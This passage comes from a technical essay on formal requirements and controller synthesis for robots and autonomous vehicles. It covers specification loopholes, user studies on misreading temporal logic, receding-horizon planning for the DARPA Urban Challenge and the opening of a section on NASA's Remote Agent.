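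Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) follow a similar idea in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*. Their "kind" controllers do not prevent the environment from satisfying its assumptions, even where the specification would let them, and their heuristics detect faulty specifications faster. Rosser and colleagues also configured slugs so that the simulated Astrobee would not sabotage its environment.

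Another option is to examine the finished controller. Conner and colleagues synthesise supervisors for robots whose actions can fail, such as when a motion planner meets a closed door. Some of their specifications assumed fair outcomes for repeated attempts and tracked which actions had yet to complete. These specifications could be realisable but still produce controllers that enter a cycle from which the goal is unreachable. Their auditor searches the controller's states for such traps and for deadlocks, and blocks conversion to executable code if it confirms one. Only one of the formulations they compared gave executable controllers in all six test cases, whichever way they encoded the robot's actions. Unlike the well-separation check, this kind of audit examines the controller itself. But it needs a goal to measure progress against, and the engineer supplies that goal along with the rest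 of the specification.

### Errors that students found only by running the controller

The students in the Spectra class could check specifications for both realisability and well-separation, but all of them reported bugs in specifications that had passed both checks and that they had believed to be correct.

Some of these mistakes came from confusing assumptions with guarantees. One pair of students wanted the robot to return to its starting point after an engine problem and wrote this as an assumption, so Spectra treated the return as something the environment would do. The robot went on visiting its targets, and the running program reported that the environment had violated an assumption. Changing the formula to a guarantee fixed the problem. Another pair made the same mistake in the rules for a "freeze" mode and found it hard to notice, because both checks still passed.

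Other errors are omissions from the specification. An early version of the Lego forklift destroyed its own lifting mechanism because the controller sent a lift command when the fork was already up. Maoz and Ringert observe that a programmer writing the code by hand would have known not to do that, but the specification did not forbid it. They then added a variable that records whether the forklift is loaded and a guarantee that forbids lifting while it is.

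Their corrected specification may still contain a loophole. The informal requirement is "always keep on delivering cargo", but the formula requires only that, again and again, the forklift drops cargo, someone is pressing the emergency button, or an obstacle blocks the forklift when it is not at a station. A forklift that drives up to an obstacle between stations and stops there satisfies the formula for as long as the obstacle stays. This behaviour does not make any of the printed assumptions fail, so a well-separation check on those assumptions would not detect it. Maoz and Ringert print only seven of their twelve guarantees, and one of the other five may rule it out.

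Automatic checks can hint at some faults of this kind. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) presents a way to detect parts of a specification that have no effect, and reports that they are common. Such a requirement may be a harmless repetition, or its author may have meant it to say more. This check would not have caught the forklift's problem, which was a missing requirement.

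So the students had to run their controllers and watch what they did. Spectra includes a step-by-step debugger, which several pairs liked for small specifications but found too hard to use with many variables. All the students relied mainly on simulations in which a program they had written acted as the environment, usually at random. Such a program also has to respect the assumptions.

Students still relied on ordinary software testing, which synthesis was supposed to make unnecessary, and their random runs missed rare cases. One pair reported that some problems appeared only once in many runs, so they believed everything worked and found out later that it didn't. Another pair made rare events more probable, and two pairs wrote specific scenarios for the cases that worried them.

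The study is limited because its students all came from one university and were graded on their work, and because no comparison group programmed the same robots by hand. It also did not test how well the students read individual formulas, which other researchers have examined in controlled experiments. Several students saw advantages in the approach. One pair wrote that 20 or 30 lines of Spectra could replace hundreds of lines of ordinary code, and another thought the junction well suited to synthesis because almost every rule there depends on the environment. It is unknown how many of the 88 specifications were still wrong at the end of the semester, because the students recognised a bug only when they saw a robot do something they hadn't intended.

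## Experiments on whether people can check formal requirements

The students in the Spectra class discovered their mistakes by watching a robot misbehave. An inspector who must approve a specification before anyone builds the robot can't do that, and if the controller is too large to read, she can check only the requirements. Many researchers assume that people can read those. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence that they can. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable or made similar claims. Three of these cited social-science research in support, and none had anyone other than its authors interpret a specification.

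Siu and colleagues then ran such an experiment themselves, using signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for continuous quantities such as distance. Each temporal operator in STL can have a time limit. For example, G[0,30](d > 1) means the distance d stays above 1 for the next 30 seconds, and F[0,30](d < 1) means d is below 1 at some point in that time.

### Judging whether a robot is sure to win

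The 62 participants came from an MIT volunteer pool open to the general public and from formal methods research groups. Each participant worked through 30 puzzles. Each puzzle showed the map of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team's moves. To win, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether every run that satisfied the specification would win, whether some such run could lose, or whether no run could satisfy the specification.

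Here is a simpler, made-up puzzle with the same kind of trap. A robot starts in column 1 and has to reach a goal in column 9 within 30 steps, without touching a red player in column 6. Its specification is

G[0,10](x ≤ 3) ∧ F[10,30](goal)

The specification requires the blue robot to stay in the first three columns for ten steps and then reach the goal by step 30. The formula doesn't mention the red player, so a run in which blue bumps into red on the way to the goal also satisfies it. The correct answer is therefore that blue can lose, although it is easy to picture a run that goes round red and wins.

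On average, participants judged 45% of the puzzles correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so a participant who always answered that a win was guaranteed would have scored about 50%.

Participants were right more often than not when a specification guaranteed a win for blue, but wrong more often than not when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning run. Wrongly approving a specification is the more serious error in a safety review, because the flawed specification then goes on to synthesis, whereas a wrong rejection only causes some delay.

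Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as English text with the nested parts indented, and some as decision trees. They liked the English best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main obstacle. The result also gives reason to doubt that decision trees are inherently readable, although these trees showed requirements, whereas dtControl's trees show a controller's actions. The complexity of the formulas had no significant effect either, but they ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols.

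Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants classed as familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Thirteen people is a small group, but this is a bad sign for any review that relies on an expert's confidence.

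### Asking participants to show their work

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better if they have to produce examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications, and could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Blue now had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. The specifications were longer than before, with 43 to 97 symbols.

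A control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other participants also had to support each answer by steering the blue player through example runs that satisfied the specification. They needed three winning runs before they could answer "valid", or one losing run before they could answer "invalid". For some of these participants, the software checked every run and rejected any that violated the specification.

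| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| example runs, not checked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| example runs, checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between the groups were not significant. With roughly 15 people per group, after excluding those who gave up, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten points. The scores also don't show that people had become better at the task since 2023, because this experiment gave them fewer answers to choose from.

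Part of the explanation may be that a specification is invalid if even one run that satisfies it loses, so three winning runs don't prove it valid. In the group whose runs the software checked, an answer of "invalid" should have come with proof. If so, all of that group's errors came from judging invalid specifications to be valid, apart from a few questions on which participants gave up.

In the group without checking, 34% of the runs broke the specification. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with example runs that satisfied it. So some participants correctly rejected a faulty specification, but based their answer on a losing run that the specification ruled out.

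One participant described a better method: "I imagined my robot was “suicidal” and was trying to get tagged." A synthesis tool treats the environment in a similar way, as an opponent trying to win. The participant applied the idea to the robot itself, which makes sense when a tool can choose any behaviour that the requirements allow. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, and testing whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who do this for a living, would be better at it than logicians.

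### Formulas that people misread

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested how well people understand LTL itself. They began after two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL at a research colloquium and make a mistake that neither he nor the audience noticed. Over two years they gave students and researchers short exercises, including translating formulas into English, translating English into formulas, and deciding whether a given sequence of states satisfies a formula.

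The word "until" caused a lot of trouble. One exercise describes a panel of coloured lights:

(Red U Blue) ∧ G Red

The left part requires Blue to come on at some point and Red to be on at every step before that. It leaves open what Red does afterwards. The right part keeps Red on forever, so together they mean that Red is always on and Blue comes on at least once. Many people forget that U requires Blue to come on at all, and they read the formula as saying only that Red is always on. Others believe that Red has to go off when Blue comes on, which would make the formula contradict itself. Greenman and colleagues found the first mistake in half of the 57 students in the 2021 class, 9 of 11 students a year later, and 2 of 29 researchers. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) still introduces the subject with two competing readings of "x until y".

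In synthesis, this misreading can lead to a bad controller. Suppose an engineer writes the assumption ¬cross U green to say that pedestrians don't cross before the light turns green. By using U, she has also assumed that the light will eventually turn green. The controller operates the light, so it can make this assumption false by keeping the light red forever, like the robot that blocked the doorway. Weak until (W) would have expressed what she meant.

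Another exercise asks for a formula which states that the red light is on in exactly one state. A common wrong answer was

F(Red ∧ X G ¬Red)

The formula F (Red ∧ X G ¬Red) allows Red to flash any finite number of times, as long as it flashes at least once. It reads naturally as "eventually Red comes on, and after that it stays off", which suggests a single flash, but F can refer to any step, not just the first one at which Red is on. If Red goes on, off, on again and then off for good, the formula is true because the third step satisfies the part in parentheses. A correct version for a single flash is ¬Red U (Red ∧ X G ¬Red), which keeps Red off until its only appearance. Two formal methods researchers and 15 students made this kind of mistake, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

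They also discuss a more elaborate attempt:

(¬Red U Red) ∧ F(Red → X G ¬Red)

The part after the ∧ is equivalent to F ¬Red. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so this part is true if Red is off at any step, and a light that blinks forever satisfies the whole formula. Greenman and colleagues, whose paper is about misreading formulas, were right to mark the answer as wrong, but they misread this part themselves as requiring Red to stay off forever after some step at which it was on.

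When people wrote formulas, the most common mistake was to leave out an "always" (G). Without it, the lift-door requirement c → X d applies only to a call at the first step. The printed AMBA rule against unrequested grants is also missing its "always".

A later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), tested more groups, some of them on a version of LTL for sequences that end. The table combines results from both studies. Groups marked with an asterisk worked on both that version and ordinary LTL.

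| Respondents | Errors, formula into English | Errors, English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 24 embedded-systems students, 2022 | 39% | 63% |
| 22 students of self-programming agents, 2023* | 16% | 21% |
| 24 respondents from a temporal-logic symposium, 2023* | 20% | 34% |

The groups didn't all answer the same questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But in every row, people made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them. The error rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday formulas, because Greenman and colleagues kept the questions that had exposed the most misconceptions. On the other hand, these formulas were only a line long, and an inspector may have to read several dozen that interact.

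### How far a puzzle resembles a professional review

Siu and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about how well people check real robots. Their participants were new to both the task and the system, and risked only a small bonus. A professional reviewer knows the machine, has more than an hour, and may lose her job over a mistake. None of these experiments tested the kind of organised review used to certify aircraft software.

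Early in their course, the 2023 students of self-programming agents answered 92% of the short, ordinary LTL exercises correctly after a single lecture on LTL. Experience also seems to help. Siu and colleagues cite Rick Vinter's work on the specification language Z, in which years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did. But knowing the machine may hinder people as well as help them. Vinter found that when a specification referred to real things, trained computer scientists tended to use everyday reasoning about those things instead of following the logic.

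The task in the experiments was easier than a real review in some ways. The red players stood still, the map was small, and the goal of the game was clear. Half of the 2023 puzzles were faulty or allowed a loss, whereas a reviewer who has approved the last twenty specifications probably expects the next one to be fine. That expectation would plausibly make people even more inclined to approve, but the experiments didn't test it.

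The biggest difference from practice is the lack of tools. Greenman and colleagues' respondents had no solver to test formulas with, which the paper lists as a limitation. A solver could have answered the capture-the-flag puzzles by itself, because a program can check whether Blue wins and so can search for a run that satisfies the specification but in which Blue loses. Hurley and colleagues needed a goal like this to mark the answers. They argue that if people struggle with such a simple goal, they will probably do worse with one that nobody can write down precisely.

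I find that argument persuasive for reading without help, but less so for a review with tools.

A good tool would leave the logic to the computer and ask the reviewer only whether she likes a particular run. *STL Debugger* works along these lines. The user writes a formula, looks at examples of what it means, and revises the formula if the examples don't match her intention. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes using the program to formalise dangerous driving situations from an international standard. The researchers found it useful even though they were logicians, but their evidence is their own experience of using it rather than a controlled test.

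Choosing which runs to show is difficult. Hurley and colleagues propose runs that only just satisfy the specification. STL makes this possible because, as Tumova and colleagues explain, it can express by how much a run satisfies a formula, which is called the run's robustness. If a robot must always stay at least 2 metres from a wall, the robustness is the robot's smallest distance from the wall, minus 2. A run whose closest approach is 2.1 metres has a robustness of 0.1, and a reviewer who sees it might decide that 2 metres is too close.

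This should work well for thresholds that are slightly wrong, but it is less likely to reveal a missing requirement. In the made-up puzzle, the formula contains nothing about the red player, so a run that hits the red player can score as well as one that avoids it. To find such a run, the tool would have to show a wide variety of behaviour, or the reviewer would have to deliberately look for failures, as the participant with the suicidal robot did.

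### When a language model writes the formula

People make the most mistakes when writing formulas, so one option is to have a language model write them. Tumova and colleagues note that translating English into LTL or STL has recently become a popular topic, and that some of the work considers guarantees that the translation is correct. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) cautions that language models are prone to errors and hallucinations, so the task requires accurate human supervision.

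The experiments suggest that this supervision will be hard to get. Checking a model's formula is at least easier than writing one. The researchers who were tested in 2021 got 15% of the reading exercises wrong and 28% of the writing exercises. But a reviewer who mostly receives plausible formulas is in the same position as Siu and colleagues' participants, who tended to approve what they saw.

Sometimes the English is ambiguous. In one of Greenman and colleagues' exercises, "Blue will turn on" was supposed to mean that Blue is on now or later, but some students reasonably took it to mean that Blue is off now and comes on later. A model translating the phrase has to pick one meaning, and the only way to find out whether the user meant the other is to ask her, whatever guarantee comes with the translation.

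Automatic checks can catch some errors. The tableau method, for example, tests whether a set of STL requirements with bounded time intervals is consistent, meaning that at least one behaviour satisfies all of them. This is a weaker test than realisability, as the lift requirements showed. Neither test would catch the faulty formula for "exactly one state" if the controller operated the light.

The model could also translate its formula back into English for the user. In the 2023 experiment, people did no better with English text than with formulas, so there is little reason to expect this to help much. That text followed the formula almost symbol by symbol, though, and a fluent paraphrase might be easier to judge. But a model that misunderstands F could well make the same mistake when translating back, and the paraphrase would then match what the user asked for even though the formula did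 not.

A more promising check would be to get two or more translations and have a program search for a run on which they disagree. If the translations for the red light were F(Red ∧ X G ¬Red) and ¬Red U (Red ∧ X G ¬Red), the program would find a run in which the light flashes twice. The user would only have to say whether that is allowed, which requires no logic. Matching a run to a formula does require logic, but it still produced the fewest errors in nearly every group in the 2024 study, at 8% for the symposium respondents.

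The method fails if all the candidates contain the same mistake, because then no run will distinguish them. That could easily happen with the "exactly one state" formula, since the error appears in published work that a model may have learned from. Somebody would still have to read the formula, or think of the run with two flashes without prompting, to catch it.

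## An autonomous road vehicle and the level of detail in its requirements

A reviewer can find a faulty requirement for a behaviour only if somebody wrote one. An engineer synthesising a controller for a car could require only that the car reach its destination without a collision, or she could also specify when it may cross the centre line and how much room it must leave when passing a parked lorry. Adding detail leaves less to the synthesis tool and the rest of the car's software, but makes the specification longer.

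Hadas Kress-Gazit, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Ufuk Topcu, Richard Murray and others expressed the rules of the DARPA Urban Challenge at different levels of detail. In this 2007 competition, run by a US defence research agency, driverless vehicles had to pass a series of checkpoints on a town-like course with live traffic. *Automatically synthesizing a planning and control subsystem for the DARPA urban challenge* (Kress-Gazit and Pappas, 2008) builds a planner that meets the challenge's requirements as long as the sensors supply correct information. The later and more detailed *Synthesis of Provably Correct Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Environments* (Wongpiromsarn, Karaman and Frazzoli) gives formulas for all the competition's ordinary road-driving rules.

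### Traffic rules as formulas

In the detailed version, the controller sets the car's position, direction and speed, and the environment sets the positions of obstacles and other vehicles. With simplified names, some of the requirements are:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| reach the next checkpoint | F(at checkpoint ∧ correct direction) |
| keep clear of everything | G(distance to nearest obstacle or vehicle ≥ 1 m) |
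| obey the speed limit | G(in lane i → speed ≤ limit of lane i) |
| stay in lane | G((on a road ∧ ¬pass) → in own lane) |
| stop at stop lines | G(within 1 m of a stop line → (stopped ∨ has already stopped here)) |

The variable "pass" is true while the car has permission to overtake.

The checkpoint formula sets no deadline, but the competition had time limits. Caltech's entry, a converted van called Alice, failed to finish one of its qualifying tests in time.

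Writing the formulas also exposed an ambiguity in the rule that vehicles had to pass over the checkpoints "in the correct sequence". Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that this could forbid a vehicle from driving over the second checkpoint before it has reached the first. The organisers did allow this, but the vehicle then had to return to the second checkpoint later. The formula in the table doesn't need to specify the sequence, because a separate mission planner tracks it and gives the controller one checkpoint at a time. An inspector who wants to know whether the car visits the checkpoints in order therefore has to look at the mission planner.

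Synthesis needs a finite model, so Wongpiromsarn and colleagues divided each two-lane road into cells one lane wide and rewrote the requirements in terms of those cells. The synthesised automaton takes as input which cells contain obstacles or vehicles and outputs the car's next cell. If the sensors detect an obstacle ahead, the automaton takes a different transition than it would on a clear road.

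### What each detail adds to the model

The number of states grows quickly with the length of the road and with what the model records about it. As a made-up illustration, take a single row of 20 cells. The state of the model has to include the car's position and the contents of every cell, because an obstacle could be in any of them. The right-hand column gives the count for a window of only five cells:

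| What the model records | 20-cell road | 5-cell window |
|---|---|---|
| the car's position | 20 | 5 |
| also whether each cell contains an obstacle | 20 × 2²⁰ = 20,971,520 | 5 × 2⁵ = 160 |
| also whether each obstacle is parked or moving | 20 × 3²⁰ ≈ 70 billion | 5 × 3⁵ = 1,215 |

With one obstacle bit per cell, the road has about 21 million states and the five-cell window has 160, which is 131,072 times fewer. The bound on the work to solve a GR(1) game grows with the square of the number of states, so it falls by a factor of about 17 billion. Even if the tool solved a separate window problem for each of the 20 positions, those problems would have only 3,200 states in total.

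An engineer might well want to distinguish parked from moving obstacles, as the bottom row does, since a car should pass a parked van but wait behind a moving one. Adding this distinction multiplies the number of states by more than 3,000 in the model of the whole road, but by less than eight in the model of the window.

*Correct, Reactive, High-Level Robot Control* (2011), an article about the Urban Challenge work, presents two approaches to this state explosion. One splits the requirements into four groups (intersections, obstacles, road behaviour and driving control) and synthesises an automaton for each. The other plans only a short stretch of road at a time. In the article's example, a road three cells wide (right lane, centre and left lane) and 100 cells long has about 10⁹² states. If the planner looks only two cells ahead, each problem has at most 384 states, however long the road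 is.

### Planning a short stretch at a time

Receding-horizon synthesis splits the problem of reaching the destination into a series of smaller ones. It relies on the observation that an obstacle far down the road rarely affects what the car should do now.

The engineer first sorts the cells into sets by how close they are to the destination. W₀ contains only the destination, W₁ the cells closest to it, and so on. For each set Wᵢ, she chooses a nearer set as the short-term goal. The tool then synthesises an automaton for a specification of this form:

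(start in Wᵢ ∧ Φ ∧ assumptions) → (safety rules ∧ G Φ ∧ F short-term goal)

The safety rules and the assumptions about traffic are the same as in the original specification, but the goal is now to get a little closer to the destination rather than to reach it. The car follows this automaton until it enters a set nearer the destination than the one it started in, and then switches to an automaton for the new set. Each switch brings the car closer and there are finitely many sets, so the car must eventually reach W₀.

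Φ is called the receding horizon invariant. Without it, a controller could solve one problem in a way that makes the next one impossible. For instance, if the model included speed, the car might reach its short-term goal at full speed right behind a parked lorry. It would have satisfied the first specification, but no controller could then prevent a crash. Φ excludes such states, for example by requiring that the car can always stop before the nearest obstacle. If Φ holds when an automaton starts, the automaton has to keep it true throughout, so Φ also holds when the next one takes over.

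The horizon has to be long enough for every short problem to be realisable. If the short-term goal were the cell where the lorry is parked, no controller could reach it. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues used the TuLiP toolbox to verify that looking two cells ahead was enough on their road network. The automata TuLiP produced have 571 to 2,434 states, and each took 0.7 to 6.5 seconds to compute on a laptop.

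These automata are far too large to read, even though each one covers only a short stretch of road. The method reduces the computer's work far more than an inspector's. Someone also has to check how the cells are sorted, how the short-term goals are chosen, and the invariant, none of which appear in the traffic rules.

A short horizon can also lead the car into a dead end that a longer plan would have avoided. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the road is never blocked. But one of the Urban Challenge's qualifying tests included a surprise roadblock that forced vehicles to turn round and find another route. The proof for the detailed planner doesn't cover this case, so another part of the software would have to handle it.

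### Three layers and the conditions between them

*Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, 2010) divides the control software into three layers. The goal generator picks the next short-term goal. The trajectory planner, which is the synthesised automaton for the current stretch, picks the next cell. The continuous controller turns the step from one cell to the next into steering, braking and acceleration.

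The guarantee for the whole system holds only if each layer can carry out the commands it receives from the layer above. Between the goal generator and the trajectory planner, this means that every short-term goal brings the vehicle nearer the destination, every short specification is realisable, and Φ holds at each change of automaton. A program can check all these conditions on the finite model.

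At the interface between the trajectory planner and the continuous controller, the model's arrows must match the car's real movements, as they did for the patrolling robot. Under the strict definition in TuLiP's *Additional Problem Formulations*, part of the toolbox's documentation, an arrow may lead from one cell to another only if, from every point in the first cell, some sequence of control signals takes the vehicle into the second. The vehicle must not leave the two cells on the way, whatever disturbances occur within the modelled limits. As on the robot's floor plan, every point in a cell must also satisfy the same basic statements.

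Wongpiromsarn and colleagues' example satisfies this condition, but it uses a very simple model of a car, a point whose velocity the controller sets directly. The controller can set a speed of up to 1 in each direction, and disturbances can change this by at most 0.1, so the point can always move in the intended direction at a speed of at least 0.9. It can also move sideways, which makes changing lanes much easier than it is for a real car. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that for a vehicle with a length and width, the permitted area in the formula for staying in lane would have to be smaller.

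Alice's performance in the competition shows what can happen when the condition between planner and controller fails. Its software was not synthesised, but it also had a planner that chose a path and a low-level controller that followed it. In one qualifying test, the van had to make left turns while merging with ten to twelve human-driven cars. In both attempts it got stuck at a sharp corner, stuttering in the middle of the intersection, and it almost caused a collision.

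According to *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, 2010), the failure occurred because the planner did not account for a restriction in the low-level controller. To protect the steering system, that controller limited the steering rate at low speeds, but the planner sometimes commanded a sharp left turn while the van was still moving slowly. The van then drifted off the planned path, and once it had strayed too far, an obstacle-avoidance program slowed it down and the cycle repeated. Thousands of hours of simulation and over 300 miles of test driving had not revealed the problem.

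Each of the three programs did what it was designed to do, so inspecting them one at a time could easily have missed the fault. Under the strict definition of an arrow, the tool would have had to leave the sharp turn out of the model wherever the steering could not follow it. That requires a model that includes the steering, which for a van has five continuous dimensions: two for position and one each for heading, speed and steering angle. Wolff (2014), in *Control of Dynamical Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, writes that computing a discrete abstraction is typically feasible only for systems with fewer than six. The van is just within that limit, which leaves little room for further detail, and the tool might also need smaller cells.

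### Passing a stopped car at two levels of detail

Suppose the car comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane.

In a coarse model, each road is a single region, so the requirement for a trip to road R4 can be as short as F R4. The car moves along a line that represents the road, so the model has no left lane and no formula can express that the car drives round the van. In a simulation of the planner with four automata, the car stopped at an obstacle, waited for a preset time, treated the road as blocked, and took a different route. This is safe, but most drivers would have driven round the obstacle.

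The engineer could instead let a lower layer decide how to drive along the road. Leonard's *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* describes MIT's entry in the competition, which used one general-purpose planning algorithm for driving in lanes, three-point turns, parking and getting through obstacle fields. With the formula F R4 as the specification, such a planner in the lower layer would decide whether to pass the van, when to pull out and how much room to leave. The formula would be true whatever the planner decided, as long as the car arrived. An inspector could read the specification in seconds but would then have to find out how the planner behaves, mainly by testing it.

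In the detailed version, the formulas describe the manoeuvre itself. The competition's rules required a vehicle to come to a full stop and check for oncoming traffic before crossing a double yellow line. It also had to keep a set distance from the obstacle when pulling out, and return to its lane within a set range of distances after passing it. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues express the permission to pass with a variable that changes from one step to the next:

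next pass = (in own lane ∧ obstacle ahead ∧ stopped ∧ no oncoming traffic) ∨ (pass ∧ ¬done)

While a car is coming the other way, "pass" is false, and the stay-in-lane rule keeps our car behind the van. When the other lane is clear and our car is standing still, "pass" becomes true at the next step, and our car may cross the line. "Done" becomes true once the van is far enough behind and there is nothing else to pass. At the following step "pass" is false again, so our car must be back in its own lane by then. Two more formulas set the distance for pulling out and the minimum distance for returning.

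The rule for "pass" is practically a line of program code, since it computes a variable's next value from the current values. A programmer writing the manoeuvre by hand would probably use a very similar condition. The specification leaves some details open, such as how long the car waits after it gets permission, but it fixes most of what a passenger would notice.

| | Coarse requirements | Detailed requirements |
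|---|---|---|
| What the formulas fix about passing | nothing | the stop, the check for traffic, and the distances |
| What decides the rest | a timer, or a general-purpose planner | the synthesis tool, within the formulas |
| What an inspector must read | a few formulas, then the software in the lower layer | the formulas, the update rules and eleven assumptions |
| What she must check about the lower layer | how it drives | whether it can make each step between cells |

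The eleven assumptions are a large part of what someone reading the requirements has to get through. Some are about other drivers, who are assumed to stay in their own lanes, never stop for good, and not run into our car when it has stopped. Another is that the left lane is free of oncoming traffic infinitely often. Without it, an endless stream of cars could keep ours behind the van forever, and no controller could guarantee reaching the checkpoint.

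### Errors in the detailed rules

The formulas are detailed enough for an inspector to compare them with the traffic rules, and the comparison reveals several problems. One is that the permission to pass, "pass", once true, stays true until the car has passed the obstacle or the obstacle has gone. If the car doesn't pull out immediately, traffic may reappear in the other lane, and the update rule doesn't require the car to check again.

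The car must still avoid a collision, but the assumptions make that easier than it should be. As printed, the specification seems to permit the car to pull out some way ahead of an oncoming vehicle and stop, because it assumes that other vehicles never hit a stopped car. If the car stays there, the other driver can't move forward without hitting it or leaving the lane. Unless that driver reverses, the assumption that other vehicles keep moving becomes false, and the car no longer has to reach its checkpoint. The same kind of loophole let the delivery robot block the doorway. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give these assumptions in English, so the exact formulas might exclude the loophole. In their simulation, the car waits for oncoming traffic and then passes normally.

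The rules for merging and turning left raise another problem. The competition required a vehicle to go whenever the gap before the next car was at least a given number of seconds, so that it would not hold up traffic. The formula for left turns only requires it to stop whenever the gap is shorter than that. A car that waits through ten adequate gaps and takes the eleventh breaks the competition's rule ten times but satisfies the formula.

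The formula for intersections has a wrong connective. According to the accompanying explanation, the car must wait while a vehicle with the right of way is approaching or in the intersection. It must also wait while a vehicle that reached its stop line earlier has not yet gone. Either situation alone should keep the car at the line, but the printed formula joins the two with "and":

G((at stop line ∧ priority traffic ∧ earlier vehicle still waiting) → stopped)

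At an intersection where every road has a stop line, no approaching vehicle has priority. Suppose the intersection is empty and another car that arrived first is still waiting. The left side of the implication is then false, so the formula lets our car go out of turn. An "or" would fix it. This is probably an error in the paper's write-up, since the simulated car does wait for its turn, but a single run can't show whether the tool was given the correct formula or just happened to produce a controller that waits.

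All three problems weaken the specification, so synthesis would succeed without a warning. They are also an argument for detailed requirements, because a reader can find them by comparing a line of logic with a sentence of English. In a system with only the coarse requirement, the same mistakes could be in the lower layer's code, where an inspector would have much more to search.

### Arguments for and against layering

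The main argument for layering is that without it, synthesis for a whole road network is impossible at a useful level of detail. Layering also makes changes easier. In the planner with four automata, the researchers synthesised the road-behaviour part once and could reuse it as long as traffic law stayed the same. They regenerated the driving control for each new map and list of checkpoints. An inspector could therefore review the traffic rules once and check only the new parts for the next mission.

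This saving is real only if the interface between the parts is clear. For example, whether a queue at a traffic light counts as a "blocked" road depends on how long the obstacle timer runs, which is set in a different part of the system from the rules for choosing a route. Someone who reads only those rules may think the "blocked" signal is simple.

The coarse planners also drove less like people. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues wanted their car to take its turn at an intersection, as human drivers do, rather than wait until the whole intersection was clear. This required smaller cells than earlier work, including *Courteous Cars* (Kress-Gazit, Connor and colleagues, 2008), had used. The choice of cells therefore limited how the car could behave before anyone wrote a requirement.

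Layering works least well when the lower layer is a general-purpose motion planner. Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018), in *Synthesis for Robots*, distinguish this approach from methods that build a controller for every arrow in the model. Many motion planners search by random sampling, and are likely to find a path if one exists and they have enough time. But the symbolic plan may contain a step that the physical robot cannot carry out, so the robot can get stuck even though the plan is correct. Kress-Gazit and colleagues say the guarantee applies to the system "at the level of abstraction of the model", and that a robot can still fail if the model does not match reality. They still consider the guarantee a strong sign that the robot will succeed, compared with putting controllers together by hand.

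That seems fair for a robot delivering post in an office, but traffic is harder to model. Other drivers do cross the centre line, and once one does, the detailed planner's proof no longer applies. A language model could try to repair the controller at that point, as in INPROVF, but a car may have less than a second to react.

For complicated vehicles, one of Wolff's methods avoids the discrete abstraction by translating an LTL formula directly into constraints on the vehicle's continuous motion. An optimisation program then searches for a trajectory that satisfies them. In his experiments, this worked for models of quadrotors and aircraft with more than ten continuous dimensions. Because the method uses no cells, it has no arrows between them that the vehicle might be unable to follow. An inspector can plot the resulting trajectory, which is much easier to check than an automaton with 2,000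 states. However, the trajectory shows what the vehicle will do in only one situation, whereas the automaton contains a response to every permitted move by the other drivers.

For a road vehicle, detailed formulas make sense for behaviour that the law already describes, such as stopping before crossing a double yellow line, because the reviewer can check them against the law. They make less sense for the exact path round the van, because no traffic rule prescribes one and many would be acceptable. A formula for the path would mostly add states to the model and give the reviewer more to read. The lower layer can choose the path, as long as somebody has checked that it keeps to the distances in the formulas and can make the turns the plan requires.

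## NASA's Remote Agent and the checking of a general-purpose planner

In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent, a program that takes goals instead of a fixed list of commands, used a general-purpose planner to plan what the probe Deep Space 1 would do. Remote Agent controlled the probe for 29 hours from 17 May and for another six hours on 21 May, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, describe it as the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft.

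Remote Agent had three main parts. The planner turned goals into a plan, the Executive carried out the plan by sending commands, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone used sensor readings to work out what had failed. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues give two examples of goals in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*: run the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position. The planner determined from its model of the spacecraft that finding the position required pictures of asteroids, so it also scheduled the turns needed to point the camera at each one.

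### One plan at a time

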